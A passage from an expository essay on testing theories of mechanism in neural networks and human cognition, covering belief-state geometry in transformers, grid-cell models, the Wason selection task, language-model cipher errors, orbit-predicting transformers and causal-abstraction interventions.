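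One of their examples is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and then starts again. It has three hidden states: a 0 is due, a 1 is due, or a random digit is due. An observer who has just arrived gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1:

- If a 0 was due, a 1 couldn't have appeared.
- If a 1 was due, which has probability 1/3, the process was certain to emit it, and a random digit is due next. This contributes 1/3.
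- If a random digit was due, which also has probability 1/3, it had half a chance of being a 1, and a 0 is due next. This contributes 1/6.

The contributions add up to 1/2, and dividing each by this sum gives the new belief that a random digit is due with probability 2/3 and a 0 with probability 1/3.

The table shows the beliefs of three observers of this process, one who has seen nothing and two who have each seen two tokens.

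| Tokens seen | Probability that a 0, a 1 or a random digit is due | Chance that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, chance that the one after is also 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, then 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three observers make the same prediction about the next token, but they have different beliefs and will make different predictions after seeing another 0. A belief about three states has two free numbers, because the three probabilities must sum to 1, while a prediction about two tokens has only one. Some different beliefs must therefore give the same prediction.

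Shai and colleagues predicted that a network's activations would distinguish beliefs that give the same next-token prediction. This allows a strict test, because training rewards the network only for its next-token predictions, and if it stored nothing else, its activations would not distinguish those beliefs.

### What regression found

They used the process above only to explain the theory, and trained small four-layer transformers on two other processes. The first, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state tends to persist and usually emits its own token. If the three states start out equally likely, one A raises the probability of the first state to 0.85, and a second A raises it to about 0.97. The beliefs after every possible sequence can be plotted as points in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. These points form a fractal, a pattern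 that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the network's 64 final activations that came closest to the correct beliefs. Plotted in the same triangle, these sums reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and collapsed when the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

Mess3 can't show whether the network stores beliefs or only next-token predictions, because it has as many tokens as states and each of its beliefs gives a different prediction. The second process can distinguish them, because many of its 36 possible beliefs give the same next-token prediction. It has five states and two tokens, and it emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations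 of these beliefs. The distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's distances (*R*² = 0.95), and the distances between next-token predictions accounted for 31%.

This result required a more flexible search, because regression failed on each layer alone, including the final one, and succeeded only on the activations of all the layers together. Shai and colleagues explain that a network can discard distinctions just before its output if the next token doesn't depend on them. Their explanation is reasonable, but a prediction that a pattern will appear somewhere in the network is easier to satisfy than one that it will appear in a particular layer.

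The theory doesn't require the pattern either. As with the bracket-reading device, a network must store everything that will matter later only if it can't look back at earlier input, and a transformer can. Somebody has built a transformer by hand that solves the three-digit task perfectly without representing the beliefs in a form that linear regression can recover. So the fact that linear regression can recover them was a discovery about trained transformers. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network uses the directions they found.

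### Adding the network's design to the analysis

The third step of rational analysis concerns the limits on computation, which Shai and colleagues mostly ignored. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, took them into account and could then predict the steps in between. The correct update is recursive, because each belief depends on the one before. Attention handles all the earlier tokens in parallel. The best it can do in one step, they argued, is to start from the average belief and add a separate correction for each earlier token, as if no other token had appeared:

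*b̄* = *π* + Σₛ [Pr(present state | token *s*) − *π*]

where *π* is the belief before seeing any tokens.

In one of their versions of Mess3, each state emits its own token 60% of the time, and a token's correction should shrink to 55% of its size with each step into the past. After three As in a row, the correct probability of the first state is about 0.79. Adding a separate correction for each token gives about 0.83, because the evidence overlaps and the sum counts the overlap more than once. The activations should therefore form a distorted version of the fractal immediately after attention.

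In trained single-layer transformers, Piotrowski and colleagues found the distorted pattern where they expected it. Attention to earlier tokens also shrank at the predicted rate. The rest of the layer then turned the distorted pattern into one that closely matched the correct beliefs. In modular addition, small differences in design can change which procedure a network learns. Here, Piotrowski and colleagues could use their knowledge of the design to predict part of the procedure, although only for a very small network and a simple family of processes.

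### Other kinds of data

The same reasoning works for data without a changing hidden state. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, define a predictive sufficient statistic as a summary of a sequence that is as good as the whole sequence for predicting what comes next. A network that predicts perfectly must have such a summary in the activations that its final layers turn into a prediction. They identified it in three cases:

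| How the sequence arises | What the network needs to keep |
|---|---|
| Independent draws from a distribution with unknown parameters | The statistics that determine the parameters, such as the mean and variance |
| A changing hidden state | The probability of each state |
| Independent draws from one of several known sources | The probability of each source |

In the first case, the order of the numbers is irrelevant, so a network does not need to store it. Zhang and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on numbers drawn from bell curves with different means and spreads. A linear probe could recover the mean and spread of the sequence from the activations. A probe on the activations at the tenth number could recover that number perfectly but the other nine only poorly, even though 128 activations could easily hold ten numbers. The network kept the summary and lost the details, and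 both results fit the prediction.

The probe was less accurate for some other features of the correct belief about the curve, and adding a hidden layer improved its accuracy on them. That improvement is harder to interpret, since Hewitt and Liang showed how much a probe with a hidden layer can learn by itself.

### Tests in large language models

Shai and colleagues used processes with no more than five states and three tokens. They acknowledge that for natural language, a full belief would need more numbers than the network has activations, so the network would have to compress it. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) suggests one way to do this. Suppose the data come from five independent processes with three states each. There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states, so a belief about the combination takes 242 free numbers. Five separate beliefs, one per process, take only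 ten. The hypothesis is that a network stores each of these beliefs in its own set of directions, perpendicular to the sets used for the others.

In an expanded version of their paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for something simpler than a full belief, the mixture of topics in a document. They found that large language models encode this mixture, as estimated by a standard statistical method, for both artificial and natural texts.

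In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the original prediction in six publicly available language models without training them. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters ("F Q V F Q ..."), each generated by one of 40 hidden Markov processes. They had invented three of the four families of processes for the study, so the models were unlikely to have encountered them before. A model had to work out the process from the letters while keeping track of its state. Its predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters, and from then on linear probes could read the correct beliefs from its activations, with a best *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and the process.

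For two of the four families, the activations contained more information about the beliefs than the correct next-token predictions could account for. Mess3 showed no such surplus, as the theory implies. Changing the activations to match a different belief also shifted the models' predictions accordingly. The results were weaker for the smallest model, and Balcells and colleagues had chosen processes that language models can predict well. They also accept that the models might represent something else from which beliefs happen to be readable.

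One alternative is a record of the last few tokens. In many of these processes, recent tokens almost determine the correct belief, so a probe can calculate the belief from them. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) reports that probes on small transformers recovered beliefs with an *R*² of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777 on easy, medium and hard processes, but that trained networks had no reliable advantage over untrained ones. By a different measure of accuracy, a simple record of the last four tokens did at least as well as the trained activations. A high *R*² by itself is therefore poor evidence that training produced the belief.

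Balcells and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by giving the models other sequences, in which each letter depended at most on the previous letter. For most processes, activations from these sequences contained less information about the full belief than activations from the real ones, but still a surprising amount.

In an experiment with more natural text, the effect was also small compared with the raw score. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary prose while steering it along one of eight directions in its activations. The active direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens, then moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea trained a new transformer on the prose and probed it for the correct belief about which direction was active. The *R*² was 0.49, compared with 0.41 on the same documents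 for a second transformer trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven.

Most of the 0.49 therefore doesn't depend on knowing the ring. The remaining 0.08 fits the idea that the first network had learned which changes were possible. This difference disappeared before the first change in each document, where knowing the ring couldn't help.

### Grid cells and the choice of task

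In all these experiments, the researchers knew what process had produced the data. In neuroscience they usually have to guess the task, and a dispute about grid cells shows how much can depend on the guess. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region next to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires when a rat is at any of the evenly spaced points of a triangular lattice across the floor. Many researchers think these cells help with path integration, which means working out one's position by adding up one's movements.

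In 2018 Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei, and separately Andrea Banino and colleagues, trained neural networks to do path integration and reported units that resembled grid cells. Because these networks shared no evolutionary history with rats, the results suggested that the task itself might require grid cells.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete (2022) challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained thousands of networks, varying the design and the training. Most learned to track position, but few developed grids. Whether grids appeared depended heavily on how the researchers coded the position the network had to report. Grids didn't appear when the network reported two coordinates, but did when it had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that fire at one location, provided that each cell's activity had a peak surrounded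 by a shallow trough. The width of this pattern also determined the spacing of the grid. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that real place cells don't have this pattern of activity, and that earlier researchers had in effect built the result into the networks.

Ben Sorscher and colleagues had already explained mathematically why the shape matters. The network has to produce the place cells' activity by adding up the activity of its hidden units. If it has too few units to do this perfectly, it does best with units that capture the largest components of the place cells' activity. For cells that all have the same shape and cover the floor evenly, these components are waves. A peak with a trough around it consists mostly of waves of one length, because the trough cancels the longer ones. If the units also can't have negative activity, the best patterns combine three such waves at 60° to one another,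 and each pattern's peaks form a triangular lattice.

In their reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher and colleagues said that grids had appeared in the networks where this theory predicts them and not where it predicts none. They therefore saw the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues reported as support for the theory.

The two sides disagree more about what the networks show than about the networks themselves. Sorscher and colleagues have a good explanation of when trained networks develop grids, and correctly predicting failures strengthens their theory. But they derive the grids from a description of the task that includes the shape of the place cells. Path integration alone doesn't predict grids, since most of the networks learned to path-integrate without them. To conclude that rats have grid cells for the same reason, we would need evidence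 that a rat's brain has to produce something like those simulated place cells.

Finding grids in a brain can't provide that evidence, because other assumptions lead to grids too. In 2023 Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others trained networks without simulated place cells, using objectives based on what makes a good code for position, and obtained grids with several spacings.

### Are optimal models just-so stories?

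Bowers and Davis (2012) made a general version of this complaint in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*. They argued that researchers can explain almost any behaviour as optimal by adjusting their assumptions. A just-so story is an invented account of how something came to be as it is. Bayesian models treat the mind as combining evidence with prior expectations according to the rules of probability. The modeller chooses the expectations, the reliability of the evidence and the penalty for each kind of error, and can change any of them if the model doesn't fit.

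Speed perception shows how this can happen. A faint pattern often appears to move more slowly than a bold one. A Bayesian model can explain this by assuming that people expect most things to move slowly and rely more on that expectation when the evidence is weak. But Peter Thompson and colleagues (2006) found that at higher speeds, faint patterns can appear to move faster. A modeller could accommodate this result by changing the assumed expectation or noise. Unless someone measures real speeds or real noise, the new model will fit mainly because the modeller chose its assumptions to match the result.

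Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget (2012) replied that Bowers and Davis had confused the Bayesian framework with the models built within it. The framework is a language for stating theories, and no single experiment can refute it, but experiments can refute a particular model. They also said that most Bayesian models belong to Marr's computational level and are not meant as claims that neurons carry out the calculations.

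This answers the charge that Bayesian theories can't be tested, but it limits what they can show about mechanisms. If a model makes no claim about neurons, its success is no evidence about them. Anderson's sixth step also remains a weak point, because each revision gives the model another chance to fit the same data. His safeguard is that the assumptions in a rational analysis are mostly about the outside world, where researchers can check them separately. In 1991 he and Lael Schooler did so for memory. They found that the past appearances of words in *New York Times* headlines predicted later appearances in patterns like those the memory model had assumed. The check was partial, since headlines are only a small sample of what people need to remember. Later studies of much larger collections of social media posts led to changes in the model.

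Researchers who study neural networks have less to guess because, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the architecture, data, objective and learning rule are all explicit. But they add that the data are complex and have resisted simple description. Researchers can inspect every document in a model's training set of ordinary text and still not know which hidden states a good predictor should track.

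In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) had to search for beliefs in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, without knowing what they would be about. He grouped features found by a sparse autoencoder and looked for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a similar shape, as beliefs about a few states would. He then used two tests of whether position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature could. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed at least one test. He labeled the corners with help from a language model. In one group, they seemed to stand for the first, second and third person, although the evidence for the second person was poor.

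Levinson calls the findings preliminary. The theory predicted where in the triangle every Mess3 sequence should fall before anyone looked at the network, but for Gemma it predicted only that there should be some such shapes, and the labels were assigned afterwards.

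## Testing a predicted mechanism through behaviour

Levinson could search inside Gemma for the shapes the theory led him to expect, but researchers who study human reasoning can't read activations, and neither can outsiders who study a commercial language model. Both groups have to test claims about mechanism by watching what the system does.

Correct answers are weak evidence of which mechanism a system uses, because every mechanism that does the task produces them. Errors are usually stronger evidence. Suppose a sealed cash register occasionally gets a bill wrong. If the wrong totals are nearly always exactly 10 cents or a dollar too low, it probably adds column by column and sometimes fails to carry. If the wrong totals are instead the correct prices of common baskets of goods that differ slightly from the ones being bought, it probably looks up totals in a table.

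The value of such a pattern also depends on what the rival explanations predict. By Bayes' rule, an observation *E* multiplies the odds of a hypothesis *H* against a rival *R* by

P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | *R*)

If a pattern has a probability of 0.9 under the hypothesis and 0.3 under its rival, observing it triples the odds of the hypothesis relative to the rival. If the probability is 0.9 under both, the odds stay the same, however strange the pattern looks. For evolved minds, the rivals include by-product explanations, and Cosmides and Tooby accept that anyone who calls a trait an adaptation must show that it isn't better explained that way.

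### Cards and cheats

Cosmides and Tooby's best-known prediction comes from the theory of exchange. An animal that does favours in return for later favours will lose out if its partners take and never give. Models of repeated exchange imply that it can't evolve or last unless participants can recognise cheats and stop dealing with them. A cheat is someone who takes a benefit without meeting the requirement attached to it. In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby therefore inferred that human reasoning should include procedures specialised for finding cheats.

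They tested this with the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is "If there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other." To check it, one must turn over the A and the 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 can't break it, since any letter may be behind an even number. In general, to check a rule of the form "if P, then Q", one should turn over the P card and the not-Q card.

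*Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that only five of Wason's first 128 students answered correctly, while 46% chose A and 4 and 33% chose A alone. In later experiments with abstract rules like this one, typically around 10% of people answered correctly.

Everyday subject matter helps people surprisingly little. Cosmides and Tooby report that fewer than 25% of people usually solve problems with rules like "If a person goes into Boston, then that person takes the subway". But when the rule is "If a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his chest", and the root is a privilege, 65% to 80% correctly check the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. They found the same effect in several countries, including among the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon.

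A high success rate would fit many explanations. Cosmides and Tooby's theory also predicts a particular mistake that appears when the two halves of a bargain are swapped. Suppose we agreed to trade your watch for my $10, and you may have cheated me.

| Card | Could it expose you as a cheat? | Does logic require it for "If I give you $10, you give me your watch"? | Does logic require it for "If you give me your watch, I'll give you $10"? |
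|---|---|---|---|
| You took the $10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| You did not take the $10 | No | No | Yes |
| You gave the watch | No | No | Yes |
| You kept the watch | Yes | Yes | No |

Under both wordings, people choose the cards that could expose a cheat. With the second wording, these are exactly the two cards they have no logical reason to choose. If wording the rule as a bargain only made people think more clearly, they should make fewer logical errors and should not make this one.

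Cosmides and Tooby list six rival explanations that they consider eliminated. Four of them show how the tests work:

| Rival explanation | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|
| People reason better about familiar things | They do well with cassava and tattoos, and badly with trips to Boston |
| Bargains prompt people to apply ordinary logic | They make the illogical choice when the halves of the bargain change places |
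| People reason well about any rule of permission or duty | In one experiment, 80% succeeded with a rule about going out at night, but only 44% with a rule about taking out the rubbish at night |
| People reason well whenever costs and benefits are involved | They don't do well at finding altruists, who pay the cost and take nothing |

Another experiment kept the same rule, about admission to a good school, and changed only why someone might have broken it. People were good at finding violations when the suspects might have cheated on purpose, and much worse when the suspects could only have made an innocent mistake. The same change had no effect on safety rules. This fits the proposed functions, since someone who breaks a rule by mistake isn't cheating, but someone who forgets their safety equipment is in as much danger as someone who refuses to wear it.

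### Relevance or cheater detection?

Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) argued in *Relevance theory explains the selection task* that the selection task shows how people understand remarks and little about how they reason. On their account, listeners draw consequences from a remark in the order in which these come to mind, and stop once they have found enough to make the remark worth hearing. People doing the task then pick the cards that would test those consequences. For example, they take a rule about vowels and even numbers to suggest that some cards have both, so they pick the A and the 4.

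To pick the correct cards, people have to read the rule as denying that any card has both a vowel and an odd number. Conversation sometimes leads us to read "if... then" statements this way. When Peter suggests buying cheap champagne and Mary replies "If it is real champagne, then it is expensive", she is denying that cheap real champagne exists.

Sperber and colleagues turned this into a recipe for making the task easy in any subject. The exception to the rule should be easy to picture, the context should make the exception matter, and the rule should sound natural. In one of their stories, the leader of a sect is accused of having virgins artificially inseminated to create "virgin mothers". He replies that in his sect, if a woman has a child, she has had sex. To find out whether he is lying, a journalist should check the woman with a child and the woman who hasn't had sex. The rule doesn't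 involve taking a benefit or giving something in return for one. They report that four experiments supported their prediction that the recipe would work.

Jonathan Evans had already reported in 1972 that about 60% of people chose correctly when an abstract rule had the form "if P, then not Q". Sperber and colleagues count such a rule as another denial. His result is weaker evidence than their own experiments, because for a rule such as "if there is a vowel, there is not an even number", the correct cards are A and 4, which many people choose anyway.

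They also doubt that the usual answers are as bad as they look. Suppose the A and the 7 each have an independent 50% chance of breaking the rule. Someone who turns over only the A is scored as failing the task completely, but will still reach the right verdict 75% of the time, being wrong only when the A obeys the rule and the 7 breaks it.

Fodor (2000), in *Why we are so good at catching cheaters*, made a different objection. "If someone is under 18, that person drinks Coke" could be a description, which may be true or false, or a rule that requires people under 18 to drink Coke. If it is a rule, anyone drinking beer is an obvious person to check. If descriptions and rules have different logical structures, people might do better on rules because of that structure and not because of any interest in cheats.

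Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *When Falsification Strikes*, replied that many of their comparisons were between two rules. They also cited an experiment by Philip Beaman (2002) that varied the subject and the wording separately. The table gives the percentage of people who chose the not-Q card (an odd number or a beer).

| Subject | Plain wording | Wording that calls it a requirement |
|---|---|---|
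| Vowels and even numbers | 25% | 40% |
| Under-18s and Coke | 65% | 90% |

Calling the statement a requirement added 15 and 25 percentage points, and changing the subject added 40 and 50. Fodor was therefore right that structure matters, but it accounts for less of the difference than the subject does. Beaman's two subjects also differ in ways such as familiarity, since drinking laws are more familiar than rules about vowels. Cosmides and Tooby made a closer comparison by keeping Fodor's rule about Coke and changing one card from beer to milk. Milk breaks the rule just as beer does, but it isn't a privilege of adults. In the beer version, 25 of 33 people chose that card, compared with 17 of 32 in the milk version. The difference is in the direction they predicted, though with so few people it could be partly luck.

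These results are a bigger problem for Fodor than for Sperber and colleagues, who would also expect people to ignore a teenager drinking milk. They could explain the school experiment too, since an honest mistake matters less to someone looking for fraud. But if researchers decide what is relevant only after seeing the answers, relevance can explain anything. Sperber and colleagues recognise this danger, and say that any explanation for a failure of their recipe must have independent support. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos*, provided a better test by predicting the answers in advance. They reported that the same rule could produce either the usual mistake or the correct choice, both when people were checking whether it was true and when they were looking for violations.

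Both accounts predict that people can find cheats without much deliberation. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* confirmed that a distracting second task didn't harm performance on social exchange problems, although performance on another version depended on people's spare mental capacity. This is evidence against the idea that people find cheats through slow, deliberate logic, but it doesn't show whether they use a specialised cheat detector or ordinary comprehension.

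Sperber and colleagues allow that comprehension might call on specialised mechanisms, and Cosmides and Tooby accept that general and specialised procedures can act on the same problem, but they disagree about which has priority. *Use or misuse of the selection task* (Sperber and Girotto, 2002) reports that Cosmides, Tooby and Laurence Fiddick argued that the cheat detector pre-empts general comprehension, which would make the task useful after all. Sperber and Girotto rejected this and maintained that psychologists had greatly overrated the task.

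The experiments give good evidence that exchange affects reasoning in ways that Cosmides and Tooby predicted and few others had looked for, but weaker evidence that a separate mechanism evolved to produce those effects. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that the subject of a problem affects language models' reasoning too, including on Wason's task. Language models didn't evolve by natural selection, so selection for exchange isn't the only possible source of such effects. However, the models learned from text that people wrote, and may have picked up the effects from it.

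### Predicting a language model's mistakes

Researchers can know what a language model's training rewarded without reconstructing ancestral life. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) started from next-word prediction, which they call autoregression, and asked what mistakes it should cause on other tasks. They compared these mistakes to human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright with a body plan that evolved for four legs.

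One of their tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq". Every coded message has one correct answer, regardless of how likely anyone is to write it.

Why should it matter to a language model? The model's training pushes it to find the most probable output for a given input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output that maximises

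P(input | output) × P(output)

Suppose the coded sentence reads "Because of this, their names were *punagrq* for security reasons". A perfect decoder would recover "chanted", because "changed" cannot produce those letters. But suppose a model's decoding is slightly unreliable, so that it assigns the letters a probability of 0.95 if the word was "chanted" and 0.02 if it was "changed", and that "changed" is 100 times as common in such a sentence. Multiplying each probability by the word's relative frequency gives 0.95 for "chanted" and 2 for "changed", so the model outputs "changed". These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did make this mistake. On sentences altered in this way, both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 produced the more ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

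McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions from this analysis. Models should do better when the correct output is probable text, because P(output) influences the response whenever there is any uncertainty about the answer. They should do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, because experience with a task makes their estimates of P(input | output) more reliable. They should sometimes do better with probable inputs, but this effect should be weaker, since networks can often handle new inputs that resemble old ones.

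They tested five models on eleven tasks: encoding or decoding text in shift ciphers, a cipher based on neighbouring keyboard keys, and Pig Latin; reversing a list of words; swapping each "a" or "the" with the word before it; counting; forming acronyms; sorting words; multiplying; applying a linear formula; and recalling birthdays. For the sentence tasks, probable outputs were ordinary sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and improbable outputs were jumbles such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They estimated the probabilities using GPT-2, an earlier language model.

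| What varied | Task | GPT-4, probable or common version | GPT-4, improbable or rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Output | Swapping articles | 83% | 2% |
| Input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |
| Task | Translating into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

Input probability had little or no effect on most tasks, as expected. The exception was recalling birthdays, where it had a large effect on every model. This fits the analysis too, because nobody can work out a person's birthday from their name, so the name must have appeared in the model's training data.

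GPT-4 scored at least 50% when decoding shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common online, and under 3% on every other shift. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain this gap. A shift of 13 is easier than a shift of 12 in one way, because moving 13 places in either direction gives the same result and a decoder can't go the wrong way. But a shift of 2 should be no harder than a shift of 3. The gap makes sense if GPT-4 had learned particular ciphers from examples, and would be very odd if it followed a general procedure for shifting letters.

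When GPT-4 could barely decode a message, it sometimes produced a famous quotation. Given a sentence about a university professor, encoded with a shift of 10, it answered with Hamlet's "To be or not to be". If P(input | output) is nearly the same for every sentence, the answer depends mainly on P(output), which is high for famous sentences.

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the statistics of text would probably be affected by how likely an output is, and any statistical learner by how common a task is. The results therefore support the idea that models' strategies depend on the statistics of their training text, but they don't show that next-word prediction in particular is responsible, since other objectives could have the same effect. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, though it still did best at 13, so models with much the same training objective can evidently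 learn procedures that differ in how well they generalise.

### Models that reason before they answer

GPT-4's scores are now out of date, and they came from prompts that asked for an immediate answer. McCoy and colleagues expected chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps, to improve the results, and it did on the cipher. Accuracy was still higher when the correct output was more probable and when the task was more common.

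Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and McCoy (2024) then studied chains of thought in more detail, again with shift ciphers. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on the probability of the output. It also tended to fall as the shift approached the middle of the alphabet and rise again after it, apart from a peak at 13. One would expect this fall and rise from a model that moves one letter at a time, occasionally makes a mistake at a step, and takes the shorter way round the alphabet, so that a shift of 25 needs only one step in the other direction. The peak at 13 suggests that memorised examples also helped. The pattern of errors supports a mixture of strategies, which testing a single cipher could not have revealed.

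Later that year, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. This made o1 a harder case for the theory, because if training shapes a model's strategy, the extra training should have changed its errors. McCoy and the same co-authors found that the errors had changed only in part. The model did much better than its predecessors on rare tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. Yet its accuracy at decoding text shifted by 13 letters still ranged from about 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also generated more reasoning tokens for improbable outputs and rare tasks, even in many cases where it got the answer right.

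In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. They suggested that river-crossing puzzles of that size might be rare online. But the two puzzles also need different methods. A short rule solves any Tower of Hanoi, whereas the river puzzle requires checking at every crossing who may be left with whom. Comparing a shift of 2 with a shift of 3 gives much better evidence that frequency matters, because so little else differs.

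Tool use also makes a model's behaviour harder to interpret. McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it wrote and ran a program. A program that shifts letters works as well on jumbled sentences as on ordinary ones, so we could learn little from its correct answers about how the model itself handles text.

### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict well without having learned the law behind its data. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in 1609, and astronomers could use his laws to forecast where a planet would be without knowing anything about gravity. In 1687 Isaac Newton explained the orbits by a force

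*F* = *G* *m*₁ *m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law covers falling apples and tides as well, so knowing it would help with many tasks besides forecasting orbits.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits from many imaginary solar systems. The model predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. To find out whether it had learned something like Newton's mechanics, they devised a test they call an inductive bias probe. They trained the model a little further on a new task and examined how it generalised, instead of reading its activations as in the probes described earlier.

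The method starts with a guess about which facts the model should track. For orbits, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that Newton's laws use. The researchers invent a small set of examples whose answers depend only on those facts, fine-tune the model on them, and record its answers to new inputs. They repeat this with many other invented tasks. A few examples never determine the answer to every new input, so the model's answers also depend on how it tends to generalize, and comparing them across many tasks reveals those tendencies.

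In Othello, for example, two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. If a model organises games by the board, then after fine-tuning on any invented task, it should give both sequences the same answer. It should also be able to give different answers for different boards.

The orbit model showed little tendency to generalise according to Newton's mechanics. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, which it did poorly. They then used a program to search for a formula that fit the sizes of the forces the model had predicted. The program found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and these formulas were complicated and did not resemble Newton's law. This suggests that the model relied on rules of thumb that worked for particular cases.

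Transformers trained on Othello also often treated two different boards alike if the same moves were legal next. When one of these models reconstructed a board incorrectly, the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the right one, which is a natural mistake for a network trained to predict legal moves. But Rofin and colleagues' experiments showed that such a network's activations can include information about squares that don't affect the next move. The two findings are compatible, because a network may hold information that fine-tuning on a few examples doesn't lead it to use.

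For the same reason, the orbit result doesn't prove that the network had no representation of anything like a force. A different method of fine-tuning might have revealed one. The failure is still good evidence about how the model generalises under these conditions, and accurate forecasts could not have provided it.

The result also doesn't show that reasoning from function to mechanism fails. Forecasting an orbit requires information about the planet's path, but not Newton's law, because Kepler's ellipses are enough. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026) changed how the transformers represented positions and added noise during training, and the resulting models fitted ellipses. When they also restricted attention to the most recent positions, which gave the models too little of the path for curve-fitting, they found representations of force instead. The network's design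 determined which of two adequate methods the models learned, as it did with the Clock and the Pizza.

### From strategy to parts

Behaviour can distinguish these methods because they make different mistakes, but it is less useful for finding the parts that carry them out. McCoy and colleagues' formula multiplies P(input | output) by P(output), but GPT-4 need not have a separate part for each factor. A single set of weights could produce the same errors. Similarly, a model that decoded every shift equally well might count along the alphabet or look up each letter in one of 25 stored tables.

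Cosmides and Tooby's experiments have the same limit. A person who treats cheating differently from innocent mistakes must register the difference, but might do so with a dedicated mechanism or with a general one that takes intentions into account. Cosmides and Tooby therefore also cite a study by Valerie Stone and colleagues (2002) of a man whose brain damage had impaired his ability to find violations of social exchange rules, but not of safety rules. If one general mechanism handled both kinds of rule, damage to it should have impaired both abilities.

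This is better evidence for separate parts than any pattern of answers from healthy people, but it doesn't prove that the damaged tissue was specialised for exchange. Jonas and Kording's lesions likewise didn't prove that some transistors were specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Exchange rules might depend more than safety rules on some general ability, such as working out what other people intend, and the damage might have affected that ability.

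## Testing a predicted mechanism by intervening inside the system

Brain damage removes everything the damaged tissue did, so it is hard to tell which lost function explains a patient's symptoms. Researchers who study neural networks can make a much smaller change with activation patching, which swaps a single internal state. The usual framework for testing a hypothesis this way is causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021. Researchers use it to test whether a short algorithm is an accurate, simplified description of what happens inside a network.

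### Swapping states between inputs

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. One researcher thinks that it adds *a* and *b* first and then adds *c*. Another thinks that it starts with *b* and *c*. Correct sums can't settle the question. The researchers can test the first hypothesis in four steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as a causal model, which is a list of variables, each calculated from earlier ones. Here *s* = *a* + *b*, and the output is *s* + *c*.
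2. Choose the internal state of the network that supposedly holds *s*.
3. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and copy that state from the source run into the base run. This is an interchange intervention.
4. Make the same swap in the causal model, and check whether the network's output matches the model's.

Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7). Under the first hypothesis, the state holds *s*, which is 9 in the source run. The base run adds its own *c*, which is 3, so the predicted output is 12. Under the second hypothesis, the state holds *b* + *c*, which is 12 in the source run. The base run adds its own *a*, which is 1, so the predicted output is 13.

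The table includes three other possibilities and a second source.

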